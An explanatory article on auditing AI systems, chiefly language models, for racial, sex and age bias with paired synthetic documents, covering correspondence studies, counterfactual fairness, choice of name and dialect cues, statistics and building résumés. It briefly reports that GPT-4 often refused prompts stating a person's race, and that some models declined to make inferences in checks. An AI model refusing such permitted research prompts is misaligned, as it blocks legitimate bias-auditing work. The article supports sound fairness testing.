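# Testing AI systems for bias with synthetic documents that differ in one attribute, and the confounds that remain

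## What a paired-document test measures

A paired-document test checks whether a system that judges people treats them differently because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age, called the target attribute. The tester writes a base document, such as a résumé, a loan application or a description of a patient, and makes copies, called variants, that differ only in a cue, which is a name, label or other text that signals the attribute. The variants of one base document form a matched set, or a matched pair if there are two. The system judges each variant, and the tester compares the judgements.

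Comparing how real applicants from different groups fare is simpler, but the result is hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating more often than white applicants did, but white applicants were more likely to be rated 4 or above. Either gap could have come from bias in the model or from real differences between the applicants. So the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and compared those instead.

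### The correspondence study

Social scientists had tested human decision makers this way for decades, in what they call correspondence studies. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one from a minority group, to interview for the same jobs. Critics objected that two actors are never truly alike, and that actors who know a study's purpose may behave in ways that favor the expected result. Correspondence studies avoid both problems by using paper applications instead of actors.

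The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Half had names such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and half had names such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points.

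Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent each employer four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and gave an African-American name to one résumé in each pair, chosen at random. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably have noticed. Because the résumés differed, the comparison works only on average. Over thousands of applications, random assignment gives both sets of names résumés of about the same quality.

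Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Because people would read the applications, this design also had to avoid detection. Each job got up to four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart, and the two members of a pair had separately drawn work histories, schools and layouts.

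### When a language model reads the résumé

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. It writes an answer by sampling, which means drawing one fragment at a time at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely fragments, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one.

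Replacing the employer with such a program changes what a tester can observe. The effect of a treatment on one unit is the difference between the unit's outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". One way around it is to treat some units, leave others alone and compare the averages, as the résumé studies did. The other is to assume that the unit stays the same over time and that the first trial does not affect the second. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch off and on feels entitled to say what the switch does, because the room has not changed in between.

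With a language model, a tester can come close to changing one attribute and nothing else. The tester can submit a résumé under one name and then, in a separate call, under another. Nothing carries over from the first call unless the tester, or a memory feature in the product, puts it there. The two résumés can be identical except for the name, because there is no employer who might become suspicious. The calls are also cheap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each, for a total of about 670,000 hiring decisions. They had a practical reason to do so. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

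Holland warned that if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason beforehand, he would doubt what he had learned from flicking the switch. Language models' answers can also vary when the text stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model sixteen synthetic patient cases ten times each, without changing the text, and recorded six yes-or-no clinical decisions per case. Any two runs of the same case differed on a given decision 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to 0 stopped the variation in three of the four models they tested on their own computer, but a model they accessed through a company's servers still varied. So if one decision changes when a tester changes the name, the tester can't yet conclude that the name caused it.

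### The quantity a test estimates

In an invented example, a company hiring a payroll clerk uses a language model to screen applicants. A tester builds 200 synthetic résumés and makes two versions of each, identical except for the name at the top, which is distinctively white in one version and distinctively Black in the other. The model reads each of the 400 versions in a separate call and returns a score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no decision on whether to shortlist the applicant.

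Write $d$ for a base document, $a_0$ for the white name and $a_1$ for the Black name. Let $Y(d,a)$ be the score that the model would give document $d$ under name $a$, averaged over many runs. The effect of the name on one résumé is $Y(d,a_1) - Y(d,a_0)$, and the test estimates the average of these differences over all $n$ base documents:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\bigl[\,Y(d,a_1) - Y(d,a_0)\,\bigr]$$

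In the payroll example, $n$ is 200, and a $\tau$ of −2 would mean that the Black name lowers an applicant's score by two points on average.

Each observed score can be treated as the sum of three parts: the model's score for the rest of the résumé, the effect of the name, and random sampling noise. Pairing helps because both versions of a résumé share the first part, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Differences in experience among the 200 invented clerks, some with ten years and others with one, therefore don't affect the comparison.

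The gain in precision from pairing depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose that scores vary from résumé to résumé with a standard deviation of 12 points, that repeated runs of the same version vary with a standard deviation of 3, and that the name shifts every score by the same amount, $\tau$. A paired test that scores 200 résumés once under each kind of name estimates $\tau$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 3^2/200}$, or 0.3 points. Using the same 400 calls on 400 different résumés, 200 under each kind of name, would give a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times (12^2+3^2)/200}$, or about 1.2 points. A true gap of one point would be more than three standard errors in the paired test but less than one in the unpaired test, where it would be hard to distinguish from noise.

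The same formula covers the shortlist if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Then $\tau$ is the difference between the two shortlisting rates, and only the pairs with a split decision contribute to it. Say the model shortlists 14 of the clerks only under the white name and 8 only under the Black name. The gap is 6 in 200, or three percentage points against the Black names. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the decision differs in either direction, is 22 in 200, or 11%. These are different quantities, and a high flip rate can go with no gap at all. (Even the 14-to-8 split is weak evidence: if each split pair were equally likely to fall either way, a split at least that uneven would turn up more than a quarter of the time.)

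Since $\tau$ is an average, it also depends on which documents went into it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the gap in callback rates between white and African-American names was 2.3 percentage points among weaker résumés and 4.1 among stronger ones, because a better résumé helped white applicants a good deal and African-American applicants hardly at all. With only the weaker résumés, the experiment would have found a smaller gap among the same employers.

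Pairing protects the estimate only if the versions match in everything except the target attribute. A confound is any other difference between them that could produce the measured difference. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a confound that older studies did not face. If a language model writes both the base résumé and the variant, it may also change how qualified the candidate looks when it changes the name.

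### Changing a word and changing a person

In the payroll test, the tester changes only a few letters at the top of a page. There are no applicants, so nobody's race changes. Holland thought race could not be a cause, because a cause must be something that each unit could have been exposed to or not. In his account, a student's schooling can cause a test score, "whereas the student's race or gender cannot." A name on a résumé meets Holland's requirement, and Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that they were assigning race-specific names, not race.

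Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the word swap into a formal standard. Let $f(x)$ be the score that a program gives to a text $x$, and let $x'$ be the same text with one identity word swapped for another. The program meets their standard, counterfactual token fairness, if $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$ for every text and every such swap, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. One of their programs for detecting abusive comments failed, rating "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. They note that they change words in a text, not people's identities, and that their standard is narrower than counterfactual fairness in general.

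The general idea comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Their definition needs a causal model, which is a set of equations that say how each fact about a person arises from other facts and from background factors that nobody observes. Take a person with protected attribute $a$, and let $x$ stand for everything else on record. Write $D_a$ for the decision that the equations yield when the attribute is $a$, and $D_{a'}$ for the decision when someone resets it to $a'$. The decision is counterfactually fair if

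$$\Pr(D_a = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(D_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. To work out the right-hand side, one infers the person's background factors from the record, sets the attribute to $a'$, and runs the equations forward again. Everything that depends on the attribute then changes along with it. Only the things that do not depend on it stay put.

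This can give the opposite answer to a word swap, as an example from Kusner and colleagues makes clear. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. People of one race like red cars more than others do, but they drive no more aggressively. An insurer who prices on colour alone overcharges them. An insurer who uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race and recover aggressiveness itself, at least if the relationships are linear. The two checks disagree about both insurers:

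| The insurer prices on | Change only the word for race on the form | Change race in the causal model, so that car colour changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | Price stays the same | Price changes |
| Colour and race | Price changes | Price stays the same |

For the payroll clerk, the causal question is what the résumé would have looked like if the same person had grown up as a member of another race. The school, address, first employer and length of a gap between jobs might each be different. A paired test holds these facts fixed, whereas Kusner's definition allows them to change, so Yashwant and colleagues are mistaken in calling résumé pairs a realization of Kusner's counterfactual. Bellibatlu and colleagues correctly write that swapping a description of the patient tests whether the output is invariant to that string of text.

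Invariance to the text is still worth testing. US law forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race, and Kline and colleagues note that an employer who acts on an applicant's perceived race has nominally broken that law, whatever the motive. A gap in a clean paired test is evidence of such treatment, but the absence of a gap proves less. Gaebler and colleagues describe a screening program that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applications. It would pass every name-swap test but could still mark applicants down for other details that reveal their race. This is plausible, since the models in their study could often infer race and sex from applications with the names removed.

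### What the design can and cannot control

In the payroll test, the two versions of a résumé list the same jobs and qualifications in the same layout, down to any typing errors, so none of these can explain a difference in how the system judges them. The job description and the wording of the question cannot explain it either, provided that the tester keeps both constant. Submitting each version in a separate call also prevents the first from influencing the judgement of the second.

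The tester can measure the other variation that remains. Running the same version several times shows how often the model changes its answer when nothing has changed, a rate called the instability floor. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, makes the tester's own random choices repeatable, but it may not do the same for a model on someone else's servers. A placebo variant, which changes a detail such as a hobby instead of the name, shows how much any small edit moves the score. In a manipulation check, the tester asks the model what race or sex it takes the applicant to be. When Gaebler and colleagues did this, the answers matched the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time in most cases. The tester can also reword the question and check whether the gap remains.

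Other problems remain even when the test is carefully designed. A name suggests social class as well as race. The tester invented the 200 résumés, and they may be quite different from those of real applicants for the job. Holding the rest of the page constant also leaves out the schools, addresses and career gaps through which race affects real résumés, and some critics doubt that it makes sense to vary race alone. Using 20,000 résumés instead of 200 would reduce the standard error in the payroll example from 0.3 points to 0.03, but it would not reduce any of these problems.

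## Choosing how the document signals the attribute

The tester in the payroll example could have signaled race with something other than a name, such as the words "Black woman" on an application form, membership in a Black accountants' association, or a cover letter in a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Each cue changes something besides the racial signal, and two reasonable cues for the same group can produce gaps in opposite directions.

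### When a cue isolates an attribute

Survey researchers face the same problem. To find out whether people are less willing to attack a democracy, they might describe a country developing nuclear weapons, call it "a democracy" for half the respondents and "not a democracy" for the rest, and compare support for a strike. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that the label also affects where respondents think the country is. People who read "a democracy" are more likely to picture somewhere in Europe, and they may oppose the strike for that reason. Assigning the labels at random does not solve this, because the label itself changes what respondents believe about both the country's government and its location.

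The condition that such a survey needs is information equivalence. Write $B(a)$ for what a reader believes about everything other than the target attribute after reading cue $a$. Two cues are information equivalent if, for every reader,

$$B(a_1) = B(a_0)$$

In the payroll clerk example, $B$ includes things that the résumé may leave out, such as the applicant's age, first language and family income. For a language model, "believes" means only that its answers depend on such inferences. If the condition fails, the measured gap mixes the effect of race with the effects of whatever else the cue suggests, and may not have the same sign as the effect of race. Whether anyone could vary race alone, even in principle, is a separate dispute.

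Dafoe and colleagues expect that a cue will usually change beliefs about more than the attribute it is meant to signal. Someone who knows that democracies are common in Europe, and who reasons correctly about probabilities, should think a country is more likely to be in Europe after learning that it is a democracy. The same applies to anything else that tends to accompany a cue in the real world. Language models learn from text in which names, neighborhoods and schools occur together, so there is good reason to expect them to make similar inferences.

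The survey researchers also tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract had no effect. Spelling out background details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Describing a scenario in which chance decides the attribute tended to even out all the background beliefs, but it raises other difficulties, and it is hard to imagine a résumé in which chance decides the applicant's race. The remaining option is to spell out details, which résumés already do. If the page states the clerk's degree, years of experience and software skills, a name can do little to change the model's estimates of those, though it can still affect what the model infers about details the page omits.

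### What each cue brings with it

A label such as "Black woman" comes closest to changing only the attribute, because it states the attribute outright and adds only a couple of words. But few résumés state the applicant's race, and developers train models to be careful when race comes up. GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt gave a person's race, which is one reason Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) used names instead in *What's in a Name?*. A label also makes it easy to guess that the prompt is a test of bias.

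Names appear on nearly every résumé, but they signal more than race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues drew on five studies with about 11,500 participants and found that racially distinctive names also signal social class (*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, 2022). Johfre tested how people perceive 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal an age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as white.

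In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what the names in their benchmark conveyed. The benchmark asks models to make decisions about synthetic job applicants, loan applicants and patients, each presented under six names that cover three racial groups and two sexes. They showed all 30 names in the pool, without any profile, to ten volunteers and four language models. Every volunteer and every model matched every name to the intended race. The volunteers also read the Black names as lower in social status in 56% of their ratings, but never did so for the white names. One of the models did this for 93% of the Black names and another for none. So if a model scores Jamal Washington below Greg Walsh, it may be responding to class. Volunteers also assumed that people with the Hispanic names were foreign-born 95% of the time, so Morla and colleagues don't interpret any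 result for those names as an effect of race.

They also wrongly assumed that white names would be the easiest to pronounce. They had expected this to rule out pronunciation as the reason white men's names scored lowest in the four comparisons where their statistical test found a consistent difference between groups. The volunteers found the white names slightly harder on average than the others, and Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest of all. Removing both Schroeders from the pool left the direction of the difference unchanged in three of the four comparisons. This is some evidence against pronunciation as the explanation, but 30 names are too few to rule it out.

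Using names to test language models introduces a confound that doesn't arise with human readers. Before the model reads text, a tokenizer splits it into fragments, and it may keep a common first name whole but break a rare one into several pieces. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) identifies this difference as a measurable source of variation in name-based tests.

How much it matters that a name can suggest class as well as race depends on the question. An applicant called Lakisha Washington loses the interview whether the model reacted to her race or to the class her name suggests. Salinas and colleagues argue that a name test measures the effect of names, so a gap may be evidence of disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that burdens one group more without a sound justification. They say it does not show disparate treatment, which is treating people differently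 because of race itself, but they note that some legal scholars disagree.

Dialect changes the text throughout. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes the work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) that made dialect prominent in this field. The models of the time expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied the speaker's race. The contrast was sharpest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A test that used only labels would have missed these negative judgements. But dialect also changes how formal a text sounds. In Haq and Saldías's own experiment, where labels and dialect pushed refusals in opposite directions, the African American version of an instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". A model could treat the same informality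 in a cover letter as poor judgement about how to apply for a job.

If a chatbot remembers its users, conversation history can signal the attribute. The tester places a real conversation with a Black or white user before the question. This is realistic, but two users' conversations also differ in topic, length and mood.

Clubs, languages and hobbies often stay on a résumé after an employer has deleted the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much these details reveal about ethnicity and sex in Singapore. They had a language model write a nameless base résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements, then added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of this section for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women), which made 4,000 variants.

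Models then guessed each applicant's ethnicity and sex. Tan and colleagues scored the guesses with F1, which penalizes both missed members of a group and false identifications, and equals 1 when every guess is right. The scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.972 to 0.130. Inferring sex took several cues combined. The score was 0.474 with only languages listed, and rose to 0.774 when activities were added, then to 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Human volunteers who saw the whole section did about as well as the models.

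The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so real résumés probably reveal less. The markers can also be relevant to the job. When the 18 models made hiring decisions, they tended to favor the Chinese and Caucasian versions over the Malay and Indian ones, but a recruiter might reasonably value a marker such as the Robotics Club. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly across different types of occupation, and that in four models the Chinese version still won most often when the résumés differed only in the languages listed. The language comparison doesn't settle the matter, because an employer in a country that is three-quarters Chinese might still find Mandarin useful, even though none of the advertisements required it.

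### One group under different cues

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues compared four types of cue on the same questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They started from 501 questions that people might ask a chatbot about health, salaries and the law, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying the wording, jobs and cities. In one question, a user who has lost weight for two days without explanation asks whether to see a doctor. The model had to answer yes or no, or give a salary in dollars. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex.

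They then added the cues. For names, they told the model that it had a stored memory of the user's first name, taken from one of three published lists, with fifty names for each combination of race and sex. For labels, the memory stated the user's race, sex or both. For dialect, a language model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated parts and corrected two. For conversation history, they used chats from two collections that recorded users' race and sex. They gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025.

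For each question and cue, Tonneau and colleagues calculated a shift by subtracting the average answer without a cue from the average answer with the cue. They then correlated the shifts across questions for each pair of cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues moved the answers to the same questions in the same proportions, while a correlation of 0 would mean that their shifts had no linear relation.

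Lists with few names in common produced nearly identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and labels correlated at 0.84. Conversation histories correlated with the other types of cue at about 0.7, and dialect at only 0.49. Shifts for the same group under different types of cue correlated at 0.66, whereas shifts for Black and white users under the same cue correlated at 0.98.

So the type of cue mattered far more than the group. This makes sense, because "User name is Tyrone" and "User name is Greg" both tell the model that it has a memory of the user, and that alone may change an answer. Results for Black names and white names also correlated at about 0.99, so a correlation of 0.99 between two lists of Black names isn't enough to conclude that the models respond consistently to race.

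Pairing removes any effect the cue has on both variants. The remaining differences in this study were small, and their direction depended on the cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the rate of yes answers for Black users divided by the rate for white users ranged from 0.96 under one cue to 1.02 under another. Tonneau and colleagues counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Reversals occurred in eight of the nine combinations of model and task for race, and in eight for sex. The most extreme ratios for race were 0.92 and 1.08, so these reversals are mostly between modest effects.

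They also estimated that a tester with only one cue would get the direction wrong 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex, if the majority of cues in each combination is right. Dialect and conversation history disagreed with the majority most often, and names rarely did. But three of the cues in each combination were lists of names, which tend to agree with one another, so the majority partly reflects how many name lists the researchers used.

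The cues differ in two ways that help to explain the reversals. Some signal the group more clearly than others, which Tonneau and colleagues tested by asking each model to infer the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer. The cues also change the text itself in different ways, which they measured partly with a standard formula that estimates the school grade needed to read it.

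| Cue | Words in prompt (42 without a cue) | Change in reading grade | Black users read as Black by LLaMA-3.1 | By OLMo2 | By GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 49 | +1.6 | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name | 48 | +1.1 to +1.3 | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 42 | −0.7 | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Conversation history | 182–288 | +4.5 to +5.1 | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

A simple formula shows how these differences can reverse a result. Suppose that the model picks up the applicant's race from cue $c$ in a share $s_c$ of documents, that doing so changes the score by $\beta$, and that everything else the cue changes adds $g_c$. If these effects simply add up, the measured gap is

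$$\text{gap}_c = s_c\,\beta + g_c$$

Suppose the payroll model gives applicants two extra points when it infers that they are Black. A label that leads to this inference 99% of the time, and changes nothing else, produces a gap of about +2. A cover letter in dialect that leads to it 10% of the time, but loses three points for informality, produces a gap of 0.2 − 3 = −2.8. Both gaps are correct for their cues, and $\beta$ is +2 in both cases.

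OLMo2's dialect gaps may come entirely from $g_c$. The model never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with answers to dialect prompts differing from those to standard English by up to 8%. Race can also matter. In LLaMA's health advice, after controlling for reading grade, users the model identified as Black were five percentage points more likely to be told to seek care than users it identified as white, while the Black cue itself added only 0.4 points.

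### How one name can pass for a group effect

Individual names within a group can affect scores differently, just as cues can. Suppose the payroll tester had used a single Black name, Tkeyah, on all 200 résumés, and the model had scored them 10 points lower than the same résumés under a white name. With a standard error of 0.3 points, the result would look overwhelming, but it would be evidence about only that one name. If the tester had used Latoya instead, the gap might have been 0.4 points in favor of the Black name.

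Now suppose that the tester uses five pairs of names, each on 40 of the résumés. All the numbers are again invented:

| Black name and white name | Average gap | Overall gap if the tester drops this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Latoya, Lori | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Tamika, Jill | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Ebony, Heather | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Keisha, Kathleen | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Tkeyah, Beth | −10.0 | 0.0 |

The overall gap of −2.0 points depends on the pair that includes Tkeyah. The last column shows that the gap disappears without that pair but hardly changes when any one of the first four is dropped. A report based only on the overall gap might still say that the model marks down Black applicants by two points, because the gap is more than six standard errors from zero (standard error 0.3).

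The standard error of 0.3 is correct for measuring how the model treats these five pairs of names. Most testers want to know how it treats Black and white names in general, and the five pairs are a sample of only five for that purpose. Their gaps have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which gives a standard error of $4.5/\sqrt{5}$, or 2.0, so the overall gap is only one standard error from zero. Statistical models with a separate term for each name also account for this variation. Testing 20,000 résumés with the same five pairs would leave the standard error at about 2.0, while testing 200 résumés with fifty pairs would reduce it to about 0.7 if those pairs varied as much.

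Real tests often use as few names as this one. Morla and colleagues used five for each combination of race and sex, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of a group. When they dropped each first name in turn, the average spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores for a job applicant moved by as much as 3.29 points, and Allison Schroeder was the most influential name. The consistent group differences they found elsewhere in the hiring test were between 1.44 and 2.67 points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also used five names per group and warn that this limits what they can say about individual names, even after such checks.

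### Choosing and checking the cues

A tester who uses names should therefore use many, and choose them from a list that records how people perceive them. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) has the fullest list, with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. Ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and sex, so a tester can look for Black and white names that people rate alike on class.

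Names can also be chosen from population records. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, took names from North Carolina's voter rolls and sampled five for each value of sex, age and ethnicity while controlling for the other two. But records can mislead about the age a name suggests. Johfre found that the age people associate with a name is a poor match for the average birth year of people who have it.

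Testers should also read a list of names before using it. Tonneau and colleagues kept the names with the strongest racial associations, and the resulting lists of white men's names included Yitzchok, Shlomo and Patryk, which also suggest a religion or a foreign background. Their Black names from the Elder and Hayes ratings included Byron, Naomi and Rodney, and GPT-5.2 identified users with names from that list as Black only 8.6% of the time. With a list that included Tyquan and Jamarcus, the figure was 35.6%. More distinctive names signal race more clearly but are often rarer, so choosing them can make rarity a confound. Combining first names and surnames can also produce a famous person's name. Salinas and colleagues excluded Denzel Washington, which their lists would otherwise have produced.

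A language model can read all 200 payroll résumés under all ten names in 2,000 separate calls, instead of reading each résumé under only one pair of names. The tester can then use the full set to produce an estimate for every name, and can drop each name in turn and recompute the gap. If dropping one name changes the gap a lot, the honest course is to report the result with and without that name. Adding rare white names helps to show whether the model penalizes Tkeyah because the name is unusual.

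Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, controlled for rarity in a test with Chilean surnames. Ten came from the country's elite, ten were common, and ten were rare, with no claim made about their status. Eight models estimated a person's schooling from the surname alone, and all eight associated the elite names with high status more strongly than they did the rare ones, so rarity could not explain the association.

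The manipulation check should be run in a separate session, since a question about race in the same conversation could influence the score. It should include the full document, because names can be much weaker cues in context. Morla and colleagues' models recognized race every time from a first name and surname alone, but in the prompts that Tonneau and colleagues used, models often missed a first name inside a longer request. The check should also include questions about class, age and place of birth, which serve as the placebo tests that Dafoe and colleagues recommend. If the answers differ between the two variants, the cues are not information equivalent.

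The wording of the check affects the result. In the Chilean study, four models declined to infer anything from a surname whenever the check allowed it. When they had to choose, three of the four clearly associated elite surnames with high status. A tester who used only the version that allowed declining would have concluded that none of the four made this association.

The attribute may not affect decisions even when its signal passes the check. The same models scored 192 synthetic applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, and elite surnames made little difference to the scores. For five of the eight models, any effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The strength of a model's association also did not reliably predict its decisions, though eight models are too few to say much about this.

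Checking whether the model recognizes the attribute is most useful when a test finds no gap. If the model recognized the applicants' race, it apparently did not use it, but if it did not, the test may have had nothing to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how their models perceived the names, and they note that weak perception could have reduced the differences they found. When a gap appears even though the model does not recognize the attribute, as with OLMo2 and dialect, this suggests that something else in the cue is responsible.

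Finally, a tester should use at least two types of cue. In the payroll test, the second could be a line saying that the applicant was treasurer of a Black accountants' association in one version and of a county accountants' association in the other. Both versions then show the same experience of handling money. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue's result separately, along with the range. If the names gave a gap of −2 and the associations a gap of +1, the average of −0.5 would describe neither. The −2 would apply to every applicant with such a name, but the +1 only to the few who list an association.

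## Building the shared base documents

The payroll tester needs 200 résumés before adding any names. The résumés should differ from one another, as real applications do, but nothing in them should hint at the applicant's race. The tester can write a scaffold (a fixed skeleton with empty slots) and fill the slots from a task pool (a fixed list of duties, projects and qualifications).

### From a scaffold to a résumé

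The tester starts with the job's requirements. In the invented example, these are two years of payroll work, a bookkeeping qualification, spreadsheet skills, and experience filing payroll taxes. Three other things would help an applicant: a professional payroll certificate, experience supervising a colleague, and experience moving a company to new payroll software. The tester lists the sections a résumé for this job would have, writes the text all the résumés will share, and marks slots for the rest.

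| Section | Shared text, with slots in braces | What can fill the slots |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | {NAME} | Nothing until the cues go in |
| Summary | Payroll clerk with {TOTAL} years of experience | The sum of the two jobs below |
| Current job | Payroll clerk, {SECTOR} company, {LENGTH} years. {DUTY} {DUTY} {DUTY} | 12 sectors, 2 to 6 years, 30 duties |
| Earlier job | Accounts assistant, {SECTOR} company, {LENGTH} years. {TASK} | 12 sectors, 1 to 4 years, 15 tasks |
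| Education | {QUALIFICATION} | 8 bookkeeping qualifications |
| Software | Spreadsheets, {SOFTWARE} | 6 types of payroll software |
| Affiliations | {AFFILIATION} | Nothing until the cues go in |

For each résumé the tester then draws one set of items at random, rejecting combinations that make no sense, such as two jobs that both involve the same one-off project. The 117th draw produces this base document:

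> [NAME]
>
> Payroll clerk with five years of experience.
>
> Payroll clerk, food distribution company, three years. Runs biweekly pay for 140 hourly staff. Files quarterly payroll taxes. Answers staff questions about deductions.
>
> Accounts assistant, furniture company, two years. Matched supplier invoices to purchase orders.
>
> Education: two-year college certificate in bookkeeping.
>
> Software: spreadsheets, cloud-based payroll software.
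>
> [AFFILIATION]

This applicant meets every requirement and has none of the three extras. The tester saves the text and makes both variants from it, adding a white name to one and a Black name to the other. Drawing new items for each variant would give the two applicants different duties and lose the benefit of pairing. Repeating the draw with the same seed should reproduce the text, but a saved copy is safer.

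### Keeping the attribute out of the pool

The choice of duties and qualifications matters even though both variants contain the same ones, because an item can suit one variant better than the other.

Suppose the tester is looking for bias by sex, and the pool includes "captain of a women's football club". The line is odd under the name Greg but not under the name Emily, so if the model gives Greg a lower score, the tester can't tell whether his sex or the mismatch caused it. The line could also hide a real bias, because a model that infers sex from the club might treat both applicants as women and score them the same.

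A degree dated 1985 causes similar trouble with age. Someone who graduated that year is probably over 60, so a variant that gives the applicant's age as 28 contradicts itself. The date can also interfere with a test of race. Johfre found that most American first names suggest an age, so the Black name and the white name in a pair may not be equally believable for a 60-year-old. The scaffold above avoids the problem by giving the length of each job and no dates. If age is the target attribute, a graduation year is one of the cues, so it belongs in a cue slot, not in the pool.

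Employers and schools can also reveal the attribute being tested. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models write résumés with placeholders for the applicant's name, employers and schools, and with no contact details. Whoever fills in the placeholders still needs to choose a school that any applicant might have attended, which rules out a women's college.

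Catching every implausible item is hard. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added attributes to existing test items, turning "female employee" into "older female employee", for example. Their rules were to change only the description of the person and to reject conflicting combinations, such as "child female employee". GPT-5.2 screened the results, and two experts then checked a random tenth of the items it accepted. The experts passed 93.5% of these, so about one in fifteen still broke a rule.

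The tester can also show a model the finished résumés with the name and affiliation slots empty, and ask it to guess each applicant's race, sex and age. Tan and colleagues found that models could often do this from languages and hobbies alone. If the model guesses "man" much more often when a particular duty appears, the tester should replace that duty. If the guesses lean the same way across all 200 résumés, the cause is probably the occupation, and changing the pool will not remove it.

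### Writing, converting or generating the text

A person who writes every document by hand knows exactly what each one contains, but is unlikely to write many, and all of them will reflect one writer's idea of a payroll clerk. The alternatives are to convert real documents or have a language model write new ones.

For a test of sex bias in Japan, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, took 60 anonymized real résumés from a public collection, 30 in finance and 30 in healthcare. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese résumé. Their instructions fixed the sections and the formal style, and the researchers report that the conversion kept all the qualifications and work experience and added nothing. They then inserted the names, twelve for men and twelve for women, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored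 each résumé under every name for two jobs, with and without two measures meant to reduce bias, for a total of 43,200 calls. Without those measures, the same résumé scored an average of 0.16 points higher out of ten under a woman's name than under a man's.

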